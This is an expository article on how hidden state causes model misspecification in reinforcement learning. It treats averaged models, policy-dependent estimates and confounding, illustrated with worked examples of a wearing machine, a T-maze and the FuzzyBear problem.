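# Model misspecification in reinforcement learning when outcomes depend on hidden state

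## Hidden state, world models and what it means for a model to be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent is a program that might control a robot or a pricing system. It chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Many agents choose actions using a model that predicts what each action will lead to. The model is misspecified when none of the models the learner can represent is correct, so no amount of data would make it correct. A common cause is hidden state, a variable that affects outcomes but that the agent does not observe, such as wear in a machine, the friction of a floor or the severity of an illness. A model that omits this variable can fit past data well and still lead the agent to choose bad actions.

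### States, observations and world models

The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, write it as six objects, (S, A, T, R, γ, p₀):

- S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
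- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.
- p₀ gives the probability of each starting state.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from time t is the discounted sum of rewards, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

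"Markov" refers to a property of the state. Given the present state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next:

Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t) = Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t, …, s_0, a_0).

A designer can always make the Markov property hold by making the state large enough, in the extreme case by including the entire history. Whether the property holds therefore depends on how the designer defines the state, and the designer can define it wrongly.

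A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models an agent that cannot see the state. It adds a set Ω of observations and a function Φ(ω | s), the probability of observing ω when the true state is s. The state still changes according to T and has the Markov property, but the agent receives only ω. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which each observation corresponds to exactly one state. In a maze, by contrast, an agent may see the same view of a door from many different places, each requiring a different move.

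The main reason people use MDPs instead of the more general POMDPs is computation. An agent in a POMDP can in principle keep a belief, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, but computing the exact belief and the best policy for it is "wildly intractable", in the words of the 2024 overview. Habit is another reason. Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, complain that most methodological work starts from a state that already summarises the dynamics, whereas in practice somebody has to choose it from the recorded variables. That choice is easy in chess or Go but hard in their own example, setting prices for container shipments.

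An agent's world model estimates how likely each next observation and reward is, given the situation and the action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early design by Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The paper gives the modern version as p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t), where θ stands for the parameters adjusted in training, o for the observation, and s for an internal summary. When the true state is hidden, the model has to infer s from history.

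The simplest way to use such a model is called certainty equivalence. The agent collects statistics on what each action did, estimates T and R from them, then computes the best policy as if the estimates were correct. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore object in their classic survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that this division between learning and acting is arbitrary, and that the environment may change after learning has stopped. After that point, the world model stays fixed while an algorithm optimises a policy against it and while the agent acts on it.

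Learned models can still be useful. Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a food-packaging line where a learned transition model with 200,000 states helped to choose the machine settings. In simulation it typically cut waste by a factor of ten, and several factories in the United States later used it. The product's characteristics varied over time on that line too, but sensors could measure them, so they could be included in the state.

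### A machine that may be worn

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn, but no sensor measures its condition. It can run on Fast or Slow, and each run produces a part that is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). On Fast, the probability of a good part is 0.9 if the machine is sound and 0.2 if it is worn. On Slow, the probability is 0.6 in either condition.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
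| Sound machine | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Worn machine | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All machines, 80% sound | 0.76 | 0.6 |

If p is the share of machines that are sound, Fast's success rate across all machines is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p. This exceeds 0.6 only if p is greater than 4/7, or about 57%.

Suppose the agent has a log of past runs in which 80% of the machines were sound and somebody chose the settings at random. The random choice rules out confounding, where a hidden variable influences both the logged actions and their outcomes. In this log Fast succeeds 76% of the time and Slow 60%. A model with only the setting as input will learn those two numbers and recommend Fast, which is the better single setting for this mix of machines. But on the worn machines, which are one in five, Slow would produce three times as many good parts. An operator who could see the wear could run the sound machines on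 Fast and the worn ones on Slow, and would succeed 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84).

The setting alone is also not a Markov state. Suppose a machine runs on Fast twice and wear stays the same from one part to the next. The second part is good with probability 0.86 if the first was good, but only 0.43 if the first was bad, because the first part's quality is evidence about wear. A model without memory predicts 0.76 in both cases.

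### Three sources of error

A prediction about the machine can fail because of too little data, randomness in the process, or misspecification. Statisticians call the first problem estimation error. If the log held only 25 Fast runs, each on a different machine, the observed success rate would typically differ from 0.76 by about 0.09; with 2,500 runs, the difference would typically be under 0.01. Randomness would remain even with unlimited data, because even a sound machine spoils one Fast part in ten, and we can't predict which one from knowing that the machine is sound.

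Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, tie the three together with a standard identity. For a prediction ŷ of an outcome Y from inputs x,

expected squared error = Var(Y | x) + Var(ŷ) + bias².

Var(Y | x) is how much the outcome varies among cases with the same inputs, and no choice of model affects it. Var(ŷ) is how much the prediction would change with a new data set of the same size. The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true mean. Misspecification affects the bias, because a class of models that does not contain the truth may have no member that gets the mean right. For world models, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) defines a class as misspecified if even its best member has a positive Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability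 distribution is from another) from the true dynamics.

The prediction of 0.76 exactly matches the frequency of good parts among Fast runs in the log, and Gruber and colleagues treat the distribution of outcomes given the recorded inputs as the best that any model with those inputs can achieve. But it is wrong for every individual machine, since none has a success rate of 0.76. A model that reads only the current setting also cannot return 0.86 after a good part and 0.43 after a bad one, so the true process lies outside the model class, which is misspecification in the strict sense. This causes practical harm when the mix of machines changes. If half of them are sound, Fast has a success rate of 0.55 and Slow is the better choice, while a fixed model still predicts 0.76 for Fast.

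A more flexible model does not solve this problem. Gruber and colleagues reject the common view that misspecification stops mattering once the learner is, say, a large neural network able to approximate almost any function, because that view assumes all the relevant variables are available and measured without error. A network whose only input is the setting can represent any function of the setting, but it cannot represent wear, because wear is not a function of the setting.

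### Why a missing variable looks like chance

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness that remains given all the model's inputs. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes these as the reducible and irreducible parts of total uncertainty. Hidden state doesn't fit neatly into either category, as the machine shows.

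If an outcome is either good or bad, with probability q of good, its variance is q(1 − q). For all Fast runs in the log, the variance is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824. Gruber and colleagues split such a variance into the part that would remain if the missing variable were recorded and the squared bias caused by its absence. The first part is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.104. The second is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.76)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.76)² = 0.0784. Wear therefore accounts for about 43% of the variance that the model must treat as chance.

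The share can be 100%. If a sound machine on Fast always produced a good part and a worn one never did, nothing in the machine would be random, yet the log could still show Fast succeeding 80% of the time. A model that uses only the setting could not distinguish this from a biased coin. Allen and colleagues make the same point with a T-shaped maze. The colour of the first square tells the agent whether the goal lies up or down at the far junction, and every move has a certain result. A model that treats the current observation as the full state, and so averages over the hidden part, predicts that going up reaches the goal half the time.

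Data alone cannot always show whether a process is fundamentally random. *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2013) proves that for every stochastic process there is a deterministic system that gives the same predictions. For an agent, whether the process is truly random matters less than whether some variable it could measure or infer would improve its predictions.

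The missing variable can make the model's predictions too certain as well as too uncertain. If 95% of the machines in the log were sound, Fast would succeed at a rate of 0.865, with a variance of about 0.117. A worn machine on Fast has a variance of 0.16, so the model would understate the randomness of worn machines as well as greatly overestimating their output.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric therefore depends on the model's inputs. Uncertainty due to wear is aleatoric if the model's only input is the setting, but not once a gauge reading of the wear is added. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features per sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty, though extra features can increase epistemic uncertainty.

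*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual two-way split of uncertainty is incomplete. In Young's construction, a hidden bit fixes the label at one input, but all the training data come from a second input, where labels are fair coin flips. More of that data never reduces the uncertainty about the bit, while a single label from the first input removes it. Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric, the kind that more of the same data removes, and the kind that only data from a different source removes. The wear of the next machine to arrive is much like Young's bit. Another million rows about other machines would not reduce the uncertainty about that wear, but one inspection would remove it. A run of parts from the same machine would also reduce it, though more slowly.

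### Where hidden state occurs and how it changes

Legged robots cannot see how slippery a floor is, and *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) describes a method for estimating friction from the robot's own body sensors as it walks. In medicine, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) models a doctor who adjusts treatment partly based on a patient's frailty and other illnesses, which are not recorded. In pricing, *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026) studies a seller whose outstanding orders lengthen delivery times for the next customer. This seller can observe the backlog, but it would be hidden state for a seller who kept no record of it.

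These cases need different remedies because the hidden variable changes differently in each. The variable may be constant. For example, *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients are diabetic and remain so throughout treatment, whatever the agent does. An agent can accumulate evidence about a constant variable, and once it has worked out the value, it can keep relying on it.

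The hidden state may also drift on its own. Andersen and Zhao give the example of a market trend in container shipping that affects bookings but does not appear in the company's data. When the state drifts, old evidence becomes outdated, so an agent has to keep estimating it.

The hardest case is a variable that responds to the agent's own actions. Buyers have a reference price, roughly what they expect to pay. In the simulator of *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026), today's price shifts that reference price, which changes tomorrow's demand. Andersen and Zhao simulate a version in which customers remember last week's price. Their conditions for learning a policy from past data hold when the state includes that price but not when it is left out. In their pricing simulations, a policy learned from a badly chosen state could earn less than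 the pricing rule that had generated the data. The same problem arises in the machine example if running on Fast causes wear. The 80% share of sound machines in the log then reflects how often people used to run them on Fast. An agent that always runs them on Fast may push that share below 4/7, which would make Slow the better setting.

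## How averaging over a hidden state ties a model to the old policy

The fast setting succeeded in 76% of the logged machine runs because 80% of the machines were sound, so the figure reflects the mix of machines as much as the setting. Any model that treats observations as the full state averages over hidden conditions in this way, and the mix it averages over depends partly on the policy that collected the data.

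### Deriving the averaged model

Take an agent that sees only its current observation ω and records which observation ω′ follows each action a. If the hidden state is s, the environment moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and then produces ω′ with probability Φ(ω′ | s′). Summing over s′ gives the chance of ω′ from that particular s. But different hidden states can lie behind the same ω, and the agent's records lump them together. The frequencies it learns are therefore averages over s, weighted by how often each s lay behind ω. Allen and colleagues write the result as

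T_Ω(ω′ | ω, a) = Σ_s Pr(s | ω) Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) Φ(ω′ | s′)

R_Ω(ω, a) = Σ_s Pr(s | ω) R(s, a).

This is the averaged model, which they call the effective MDP. For the machine, it gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The formula assumes that whoever chose the actions saw no more than ω. If an operator could see the wear, the weights would also depend on the action, which is confounding.

In the T-maze, a blue start square means the goal is up at the junction, and a red one means it is down. The two colours are equally likely and the junction looks the same in both cases, so each hidden state has a weight of ½ there. The averaged model therefore gives going up a success probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and going down the same. More careful planning with this model can't help, because no choice at the junction has a predicted success probability above ½. An agent that remembers the first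 colour, however, reaches the goal every time.

Even the ½ depends on how the agent that collected the data behaved. If that agent had walked down the corridor only from blue squares and stayed put on red ones, the goal would have been up on every visit to the junction, and the averaged model would give going up a success probability of 1. A new agent that relied on this model and also set off from red squares would fail in every red episode.

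The general formula for the weights shows the same dependence. Let c(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted by γ. It satisfies

c(s) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_z c(z) Σ_ω Σ_a Φ(ω | z) π(a | ω) T(s | z, a),

where z runs over the states the agent might have come from. Pr(s | ω) is then proportional to c(s)Φ(ω | s). The policy π appears in the equation for c, so changing the policy generally changes the weights, and with them T_Ω, although T and Φ stay exactly as they were. In an ordinary MDP this can't happen, because every weight is 1 whatever the policy, and the policy affects only how much data the agent gathers about each state.

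### A different mix of machines

Suppose the factory takes over a second plant, and now only 40% of its machines are sound. Sound and worn machines work just as they did before. Fast now succeeds at a rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, but a fixed model still predicts 0.76 and ranks it above Slow, which would give 0.6. An agent that saw the wear would get 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72. The factory lost 0.08 good parts per run under the old mix because it had no wear gauge, and it now loses 0.24 because of the missing gauge and the outdated model together.

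The model's figure for Slow is still correct, because wear does not affect Slow. All of the error is in the figure for Fast, the setting an agent using the model would choose. An agent that could see the wear would need no new data, because its rule of running sound machines on Fast and worn ones on Slow is right for any mix of the two.

### A policy that changes the mix

An agent can also change the mix itself. Let each run on Fast wear out a sound machine with probability 0.1. Slow now includes servicing, and each run on Slow restores a worn machine with probability 0.5. If a policy picks Fast at random on a share f of runs, the share p of sound machines settles where wear and repair balance:

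0.1 × f × p = 0.5 × (1 − f) × (1 − p), so p = 5(1 − f) / (5 − 4f).

The success rate of Fast is still 0.2 + 0.7p, but p now depends on the policy.

| Share of runs on Fast | Share of machines sound | Success rate of Fast | Success rate of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.8% | 0.885 | 0.628 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 0.783 | 0.692 |
| 90% | 35.7% | 0.450 | 0.465 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Suppose the log comes from a cautious operator who used Fast on a random 10% of runs. Fast succeeded 88.5% of the time and Slow 60%, and both figures are accurate and free of confounding. Under the averaged model, the best policy is to use Fast on every run, with a predicted success rate of 88.5%. But under that policy the machines wear out and nothing repairs them, so the success rate falls to 20%, well below the cautious operator's 63%.

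The decline is delayed because the new policy starts with machines that the old policy kept in good order. Fast does worse than Slow only from the seventh run onward. Over the first ten runs on each machine, the new policy averages about 0.65, slightly better than the old one, so a trial of that length would favour the new policy even though it ends at 0.2.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore described this problem in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent applies certainty equivalence to observations that are not Markov, the transition probabilities it estimates depend on the policy it followed, so they change when it adopts a new policy. They write that the method may give plausible results in some cases, but "there are no guarantees".

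Refitting the model to data from the new policy does not fix the problem for this machine, because the refitted model gives a higher estimate to whichever setting the agent has used less. After a long spell on Fast, the estimate for Fast is 0.2, and the agent switches to Slow. After a long spell on Slow with an occasional trial of Fast, the estimate for Fast is nearly 0.9, and the agent switches back.

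### Failures that come in runs

In the earlier example where wear never changes and 80% of machines are sound, the averaged model has the right success rate for Fast over the whole factory, but it assumes parts fail independently. Under that assumption, the chance of two bad parts in a row is 0.24² = 0.058. The true chance is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.136, because most pairs of failures come from worn machines. For ten bad parts in a row, the model gives a chance of about one in 1.6 million, while the true chance is about one in 47.

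The model understates risk. For 100 parts from one machine on Fast, it predicts 76 good parts with a standard deviation of about 4. The mean is right, but sound machines make about 90 good parts and worn ones about 20, so the true standard deviation is 28. Fewer than 50 good parts would be about six standard deviations below the mean under the model, yet roughly one machine in five makes that few.

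After a single bad part on Fast, the next part on Fast has a 0.43 chance of being good, so switching to Slow would be better. But a policy optimised on the averaged model also fails to react to bad parts, and keeps running Fast however many come out.

This kind of dependence also undermines the usual guarantees for learned models. In *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) study an agent that sees only groups of states and builds its model by counting transitions between the groups. Standard proofs that such counts converge assume independent samples. Starre and colleagues construct a four-state example with a single action in which two successive samples from the same group are not independent, because the agent's hidden state at the first sample affects its state at the second. They recover a guarantee with inequalities for martingales,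 a class of random sequences that need not be independent. But the guarantee is that the counts approach an average over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent sampled each one, so even a perfect estimate of that average depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data.

Losing the hidden state's persistence also distorts estimates of long-run value. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes two observations that both lead to a third with no immediate payoff. One step later, the agent reliably receives a payoff of 2 if it came from the first observation, but not if it came from the second. An algorithm that values each observation by its immediate payoff plus the value of the next observation gives the first two the same value, because the third looks the same on both routes.

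### What a policy without memory can achieve

An agent that solves the averaged model ends up with a memoryless policy, one that chooses each action from the current observation alone. Part of its loss comes from the lack of memory and part from the model. Singh and colleagues isolate the first part with an example that has two hidden states, one observation and two actions, A and B. In one state, A pays R and moves the environment to the other state, where A costs R and changes nothing. B does the reverse. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are as follows:

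- An agent that sees the state earns 1 at every step, a return of 10.
- An agent that always takes the same action earns at best 1 once and then −1 forever, a return of −8.
- An agent that flips a coin at each step averages 0.
- An agent that alternates A and B earns at worst −1 once and then 1 forever, a return of 8.

The gap between the first two is 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as R grows, so confusing just two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount. Singh and colleagues call the hope that performance will degrade gracefully "unfounded". The example also shows that a random memoryless policy can beat every deterministic one, which never happens in an MDP because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Alternating does better still, but the agent has to remember which action comes next.

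The 1996 survey has a similar example. A robot must get from an office to a printer and may end up in either of two hallways that look alike but require different moves. Any deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average, because it gets stuck in one of the hallways. The best random policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west otherwise. Kaelbling and colleagues take the irrational number in such a small problem as a sign of how hard exact solutions are. Finding the best memoryless policy, whether deterministic or random, is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

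The machine that wears behaves in the same way. The success rate of all runs, as a function of the share f of runs on Fast, is

0.6 + f(1.5 − 1.9f) / (5 − 4f).

Always using Slow gives 0.6 and always using Fast gives 0.2, but using Fast at random on 49% of runs gives 0.692. Strict alternation gives 0.718, and an agent that could see the wear would get 0.85. An agent using the averaged model does not arrive at 49%, even if it keeps refitting the model. When Fast makes up 79% of runs, exactly 4/7 of the machines are sound, both settings succeed 60% of the time, and the model gives no reason to change. The model accurately describes the data from this policy, yet the policy does no better than always using Slow. The model omits the fact that a run on Slow also improves later runs on Fast.

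The formula is a ratio of two polynomials. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) proves that the expected discounted reward of a memoryless policy always has this form. When only the choice at one observation varies, the degree of the polynomials is at most the number of hidden states that can produce that observation, which is two for the machine. More hidden states behind an observation can therefore complicate the search for a good policy. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs* (Anderson and Montúfar, 2026) finds that the reward can have isolated local peaks, where every small change to the policy lowers the reward although a better policy exists elsewhere. These peaks depend on the distribution of starting states, so a different starting mix of machines could change where a search gets stuck.

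This is the same problem that made the always-Fast policy fail. Singh and colleagues explain that changing the policy changes both the value of each hidden state and how often each state lies behind each observation, so there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every observation. They therefore recommend judging policies by average payoff per step, which gives each policy a single score.

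Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, design an algorithm to handle this double effect. In an MDP, a planner can improve the choice of action at every time step at once. With hidden state, a change at one step shifts the distribution of hidden states at later steps, so an improvement computed from the old distribution may actually lower the return. Their algorithm therefore changes the policy at one time step and recomputes what that change has affected before moving to the next, sweeping forwards and backwards through the episode. The expected return never falls, and the algorithm stops at a policy that no change at a single step can improve, though a better policy may still exist.

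The performance lost by using a policy without memory varies a good deal in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier, whose method for computing memoryless policies came within 20% of the best achievable value in 60% of the problems. But that method starts from a model that includes the hidden states, so it can account for how a policy changes their mix. A planner with only an averaged model can't do this, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well such a planner would perform.

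Some policies use a short window of recent history, which is a compromise between no memory and complete memory. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) gives conditions under which the loss from a limited window shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. Roughly, the controller has to keep the system stable, and old evidence has to lose its influence on the belief quickly enough.

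Agents that learn without a world model depend on the policy in the same way. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action directly from experience. In an MDP, it learns the same values under any exploration policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues prove that when there is hidden state and the exploration policy is fixed and random, Q-learning converges to the solution of equations that weight each hidden state by how often it occurs under that policy. These are the equations of the averaged model, so exploring differently can produce different values. Allen and colleagues prove a similar result for the simplest form of temporal-difference learning and use it to construct the lambda-discrepancy, a measure for detecting missing state.

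### When averaging is harmless

Averaging does no harm if the hidden variable is fresh noise: a new draw at every step, always from the same distribution, that neither earlier draws nor earlier actions influence. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, shows that the observed part of the environment is then a genuine MDP. If u is the hidden variable and x the observed state, its transition probabilities are

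P(x′ | x, a) = Σ_u p(u) P(x′ | x, u, a).

The weights p(u) do not contain the policy, so no change of policy can make them out of date.

The machine would meet this condition if a dispatcher sent each part to a machine picked at random from a large pool in which the share of sound machines stayed at 80%. Fast would then succeed on 76% of parts under any policy. One failure would give no information about the next part, so memory would not help. A gauge would still raise the success rate to 84%, but no agent without one could do better than 76%.

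Bruns-Smith's example of fresh noise is an oil-price shock from an earthquake in an oil field, which a central bank might reasonably treat as independent from one quarter to the next. A patient's socio-economic status, by contrast, rarely changes between visits, and medical records often omit it. Assigning treatments at random removes the confounding from a persistent variable like this, but the observed data are still not Markov, and many standard methods for evaluating a new policy from old data give biased answers.

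Allen and colleagues prove a somewhat more general result, that averaging also loses nothing if the hidden states that look alike always occur in the same proportions, whatever state and action came before. The T-maze doesn't meet this condition, because the colour of the start square determines which version of the junction the agent will reach.

Averaging can also be nearly harmless if the hidden states behind each observation behave almost alike. Starre and colleagues quote a bound for this case. If the rewards and the transition probabilities of states that look alike differ by at most η, and there are n distinct observations, then the policy that is optimal in the averaged model loses at most

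(2η + 2γ(n − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²

compared with an agent that sees everything. The bound holds for any weights, so it covers changes of policy too. It is a loose bound, though. With one observation, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. A difference of η = 0.001 then allows a loss of up to 20, and η = 0.01 allows 200, which rules out nothing. For sound and worn machines on Fast, η is 0.7.

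When the noise is drawn fresh at each step, the true averages exist, but a log may not be enough to estimate them. If the person who chose the logged actions could see the noise and responded to it, the frequencies in the log will generally differ from those under a new policy.

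## When past decisions depended on what the model cannot see

If the operator who chose the logged settings could see the wear, each setting's success rate in the log depends partly on which machines the operator used it for. This confounding can mislead an agent even if the mix of machines never changes.

Suppose a factory has 2,000 machines, half of them sound and half worn, and each makes one part. The operator uses Fast on 95% of the sound machines and 5% of the worn ones. Fast then runs on 950 sound machines, which make 855 good parts, and on 50 worn ones, which make 10. Its success rate in the log is 0.865, against 0.6 for Slow, so a model whose only input is the setting recommends Fast for every machine. But if all 2,000 machines ran on Fast, they would make 1,100 good parts, a rate of 0.55, which is worse than Slow and far below the operator's overall success rate of 0.73.

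A more skilled operator would make the log more misleading. If the operator ran every machine in sound condition on Fast and every worn one on Slow, the log would show a success rate of 0.9 for Fast, but using Fast on every machine would still give 0.55.

### Observing an action and setting it

The figure 0.865 is the frequency of good parts among machines that the operator chose to run on Fast, written P(y | a). The figure 0.55 is the chance of a good part when the agent itself sets the machine to Fast. This is called the interventional probability and is written P(y | do(a)), using the do-operator. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with sailors and scurvy in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*. P(healthy | fruit) is the probability that a sailor who happened to eat fruit is healthy, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability that a sailor is healthy when the whole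 crew has to eat fruit.

Let u be the hidden variable, x what the agent observes, a the action and y the outcome. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, set the two formulas side by side. In general form they are

observed: P(y | x, a) = Σ_u P(u | x, a) P(y | x, a, u)

set by the agent: P(y | x, do(a)) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, a, u).

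The two formulas differ only in their weights. Of the machines the operator ran on Fast, 95% were sound, so the first formula gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. Of all machines, 50% are sound, so the second gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Bayes' rule links the two sets of weights. If π_b is the policy that produced the log, then

P(u | x, a) = P(u | x) × π_b(a | x, u) / π_b(a | x).

When the old policy ignored u, the fraction equals 1 and there is no bias. There is also no bias when u has no effect on the outcome, which is why the log's figure for Slow is correct. Bruns-Smith shows that in every other case, multiplying each logged outcome by the inverse of the fraction removes the bias. For Fast, the inverse is 0.5/0.95 for a sound machine and 0.5/0.05 for a worn one. The 855 good parts from sound machines then count as 450 and the 10 from worn machines as 100, which gives 550 out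 of 1,000. But computing these weights requires knowing which machines were worn.

A longer log does not help. Suppose that in a second factory 95% of the machines are sound and the operator tosses a coin to choose the setting. As in the first factory's log, half the parts come from Fast, with a success rate of 0.865, and half from Slow, with a rate of 0.6. The two logs are statistically identical, yet running every machine on Fast would give a success rate of 0.55 in the first factory and 0.865 in the second. No method that uses only settings and outcomes can tell the factories apart, so every remedy needs an assumption or a measurement from outside the log.

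Researchers in reinforcement learning have often been able to ignore this problem. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that they usually have a simulator in which they can try any action, whereas economists mostly work with records of choices that people made for reasons missing from the data. An agent that learns from a fixed log is in the same position as the economists.

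### An agent that confounds its own model

An agent's own experience can be confounded, even without a human operator. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability ½. It sees which bear it has met, then either hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. Going to the forest and hugging whichever bear is there therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

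The agent plans with a partial model, which predicts the reward from the starting point and the sequence of actions, but leaves out what the agent sees along the way. Designers build such models because predicting a full image at every step takes a lot of computation. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, uses one.

Suppose the agent has already learned to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, and does the right thing 90% of the time. Then nine out of ten hugs in its experience went to teddy bears, so the partial model assigns "visit the forest, then hug" a value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. As the agent improves, this value approaches 1.

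If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it should do so, because even an agent that always reacts correctly to the bear gets only 0.5 on average in the forest. But an agent that relies on the partial model expects at least 0.85 from the forest, so it goes there.

Rezende and colleagues conclude that any information about the environment that the policy uses and the model lacks is a confounder for that model. They suggest that a medical model could make the same mistake by learning that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

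Replacing the learned values with interventional ones removes the false optimism but isn't enough for good planning. The interventional values, 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, apply to an agent that commits to an action before it sees the bear. The model also has to evaluate policies that choose actions based on what the agent sees.

The repair that Rezende and colleagues propose relies on the designer's control over the inside of the agent. The designer picks a variable z through which everything the agent knows must pass on its way to the action. One choice is the intended action, which the agent usually carries out but occasionally replaces with a random one in order to explore. Once z is fixed, only chance decides whether the agent actually hugs, so the type of bear no longer distorts the comparison. The model learns how often each z occurs and what follows each combination of z and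 a. It then computes

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | z, a),

a formula known as backdoor adjustment. If the agent always intends to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, the model learns that a hug pays 1 when the agent intended it and −0.5 when exploration caused it. Each intention occurs half the time, so the value of hugging comes out at 0.25. The same model gives 0.5 for a policy that follows the intention, so the agent correctly prefers to stay at home.

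This works only if every action sometimes occurs with every intention, so the agent has to explore. The designer doesn't need to test the other assumption, that all influence passes through z, because they wrote the program.

Nobody can inspect a human operator's reasoning in that way, but the factory could use a similar method. It could record the setting the operator requests and override the request at random on a few runs. Fast would succeed 86.5% of the time on machines where the operator requested Fast and 23.5% of the time on the others. Each request covers half the machines, so Fast's overall success rate would be the average of the two, 55%.

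To test the repair, Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated the model that unlimited data from each would produce. The uncorrected model overestimated value by more as the policy that generated its data improved. The corrected model's plans were always at least as good as that policy, and the agent could always achieve the value the model predicted. Even data from a very bad policy was useful, since the agent could plan to do the opposite of the intended action.

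Among agents trained entirely inside models learned from the 90% policy, those trained in the uncorrected model earned a reward below 0.6, although the model predicted one above 0.6. Those trained in the corrected model earned the best possible reward, which the model predicted accurately.

The problem also appeared in larger environments. In a small version of Pac-Man, tree search earned visibly less reward with the uncorrected model than with the corrected one. In a three-dimensional maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model accurately predicted that the agent would find food about half the time, while the uncorrected model was too optimistic.

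MuZero performed surprisingly well without the correction. Rezende and colleagues attribute this partly to its estimate of the first action's value, which is not confounded and offsets some of the errors deeper in the search. Their correction covers only changes of policy, so the corrected model would also be wrong if more grizzlies moved into the forest.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

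If nobody recorded the confounder, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The analyst assumes that the hidden variable can raise or lower the odds of an action by at most a factor of Γ from their average, where Γ = 1 means no confounding. Fast and Slow are equally common in the factory's log, so Γ = 2 means that the operator runs any given machine on Fast with a probability between ⅓ and ⅔.

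Each bad part made on Fast could then represent up to (1 + Γ)/2 bad parts the factory would make if it ran every machine on Fast. Together with the other limits in Bruns-Smith, this limit gives the lowest success rate for Fast that is consistent with the log.

| Γ | Probability that the operator runs a given machine on Fast | Lowest possible success rate of Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.865 |
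| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.595 |
| 19 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.455 |

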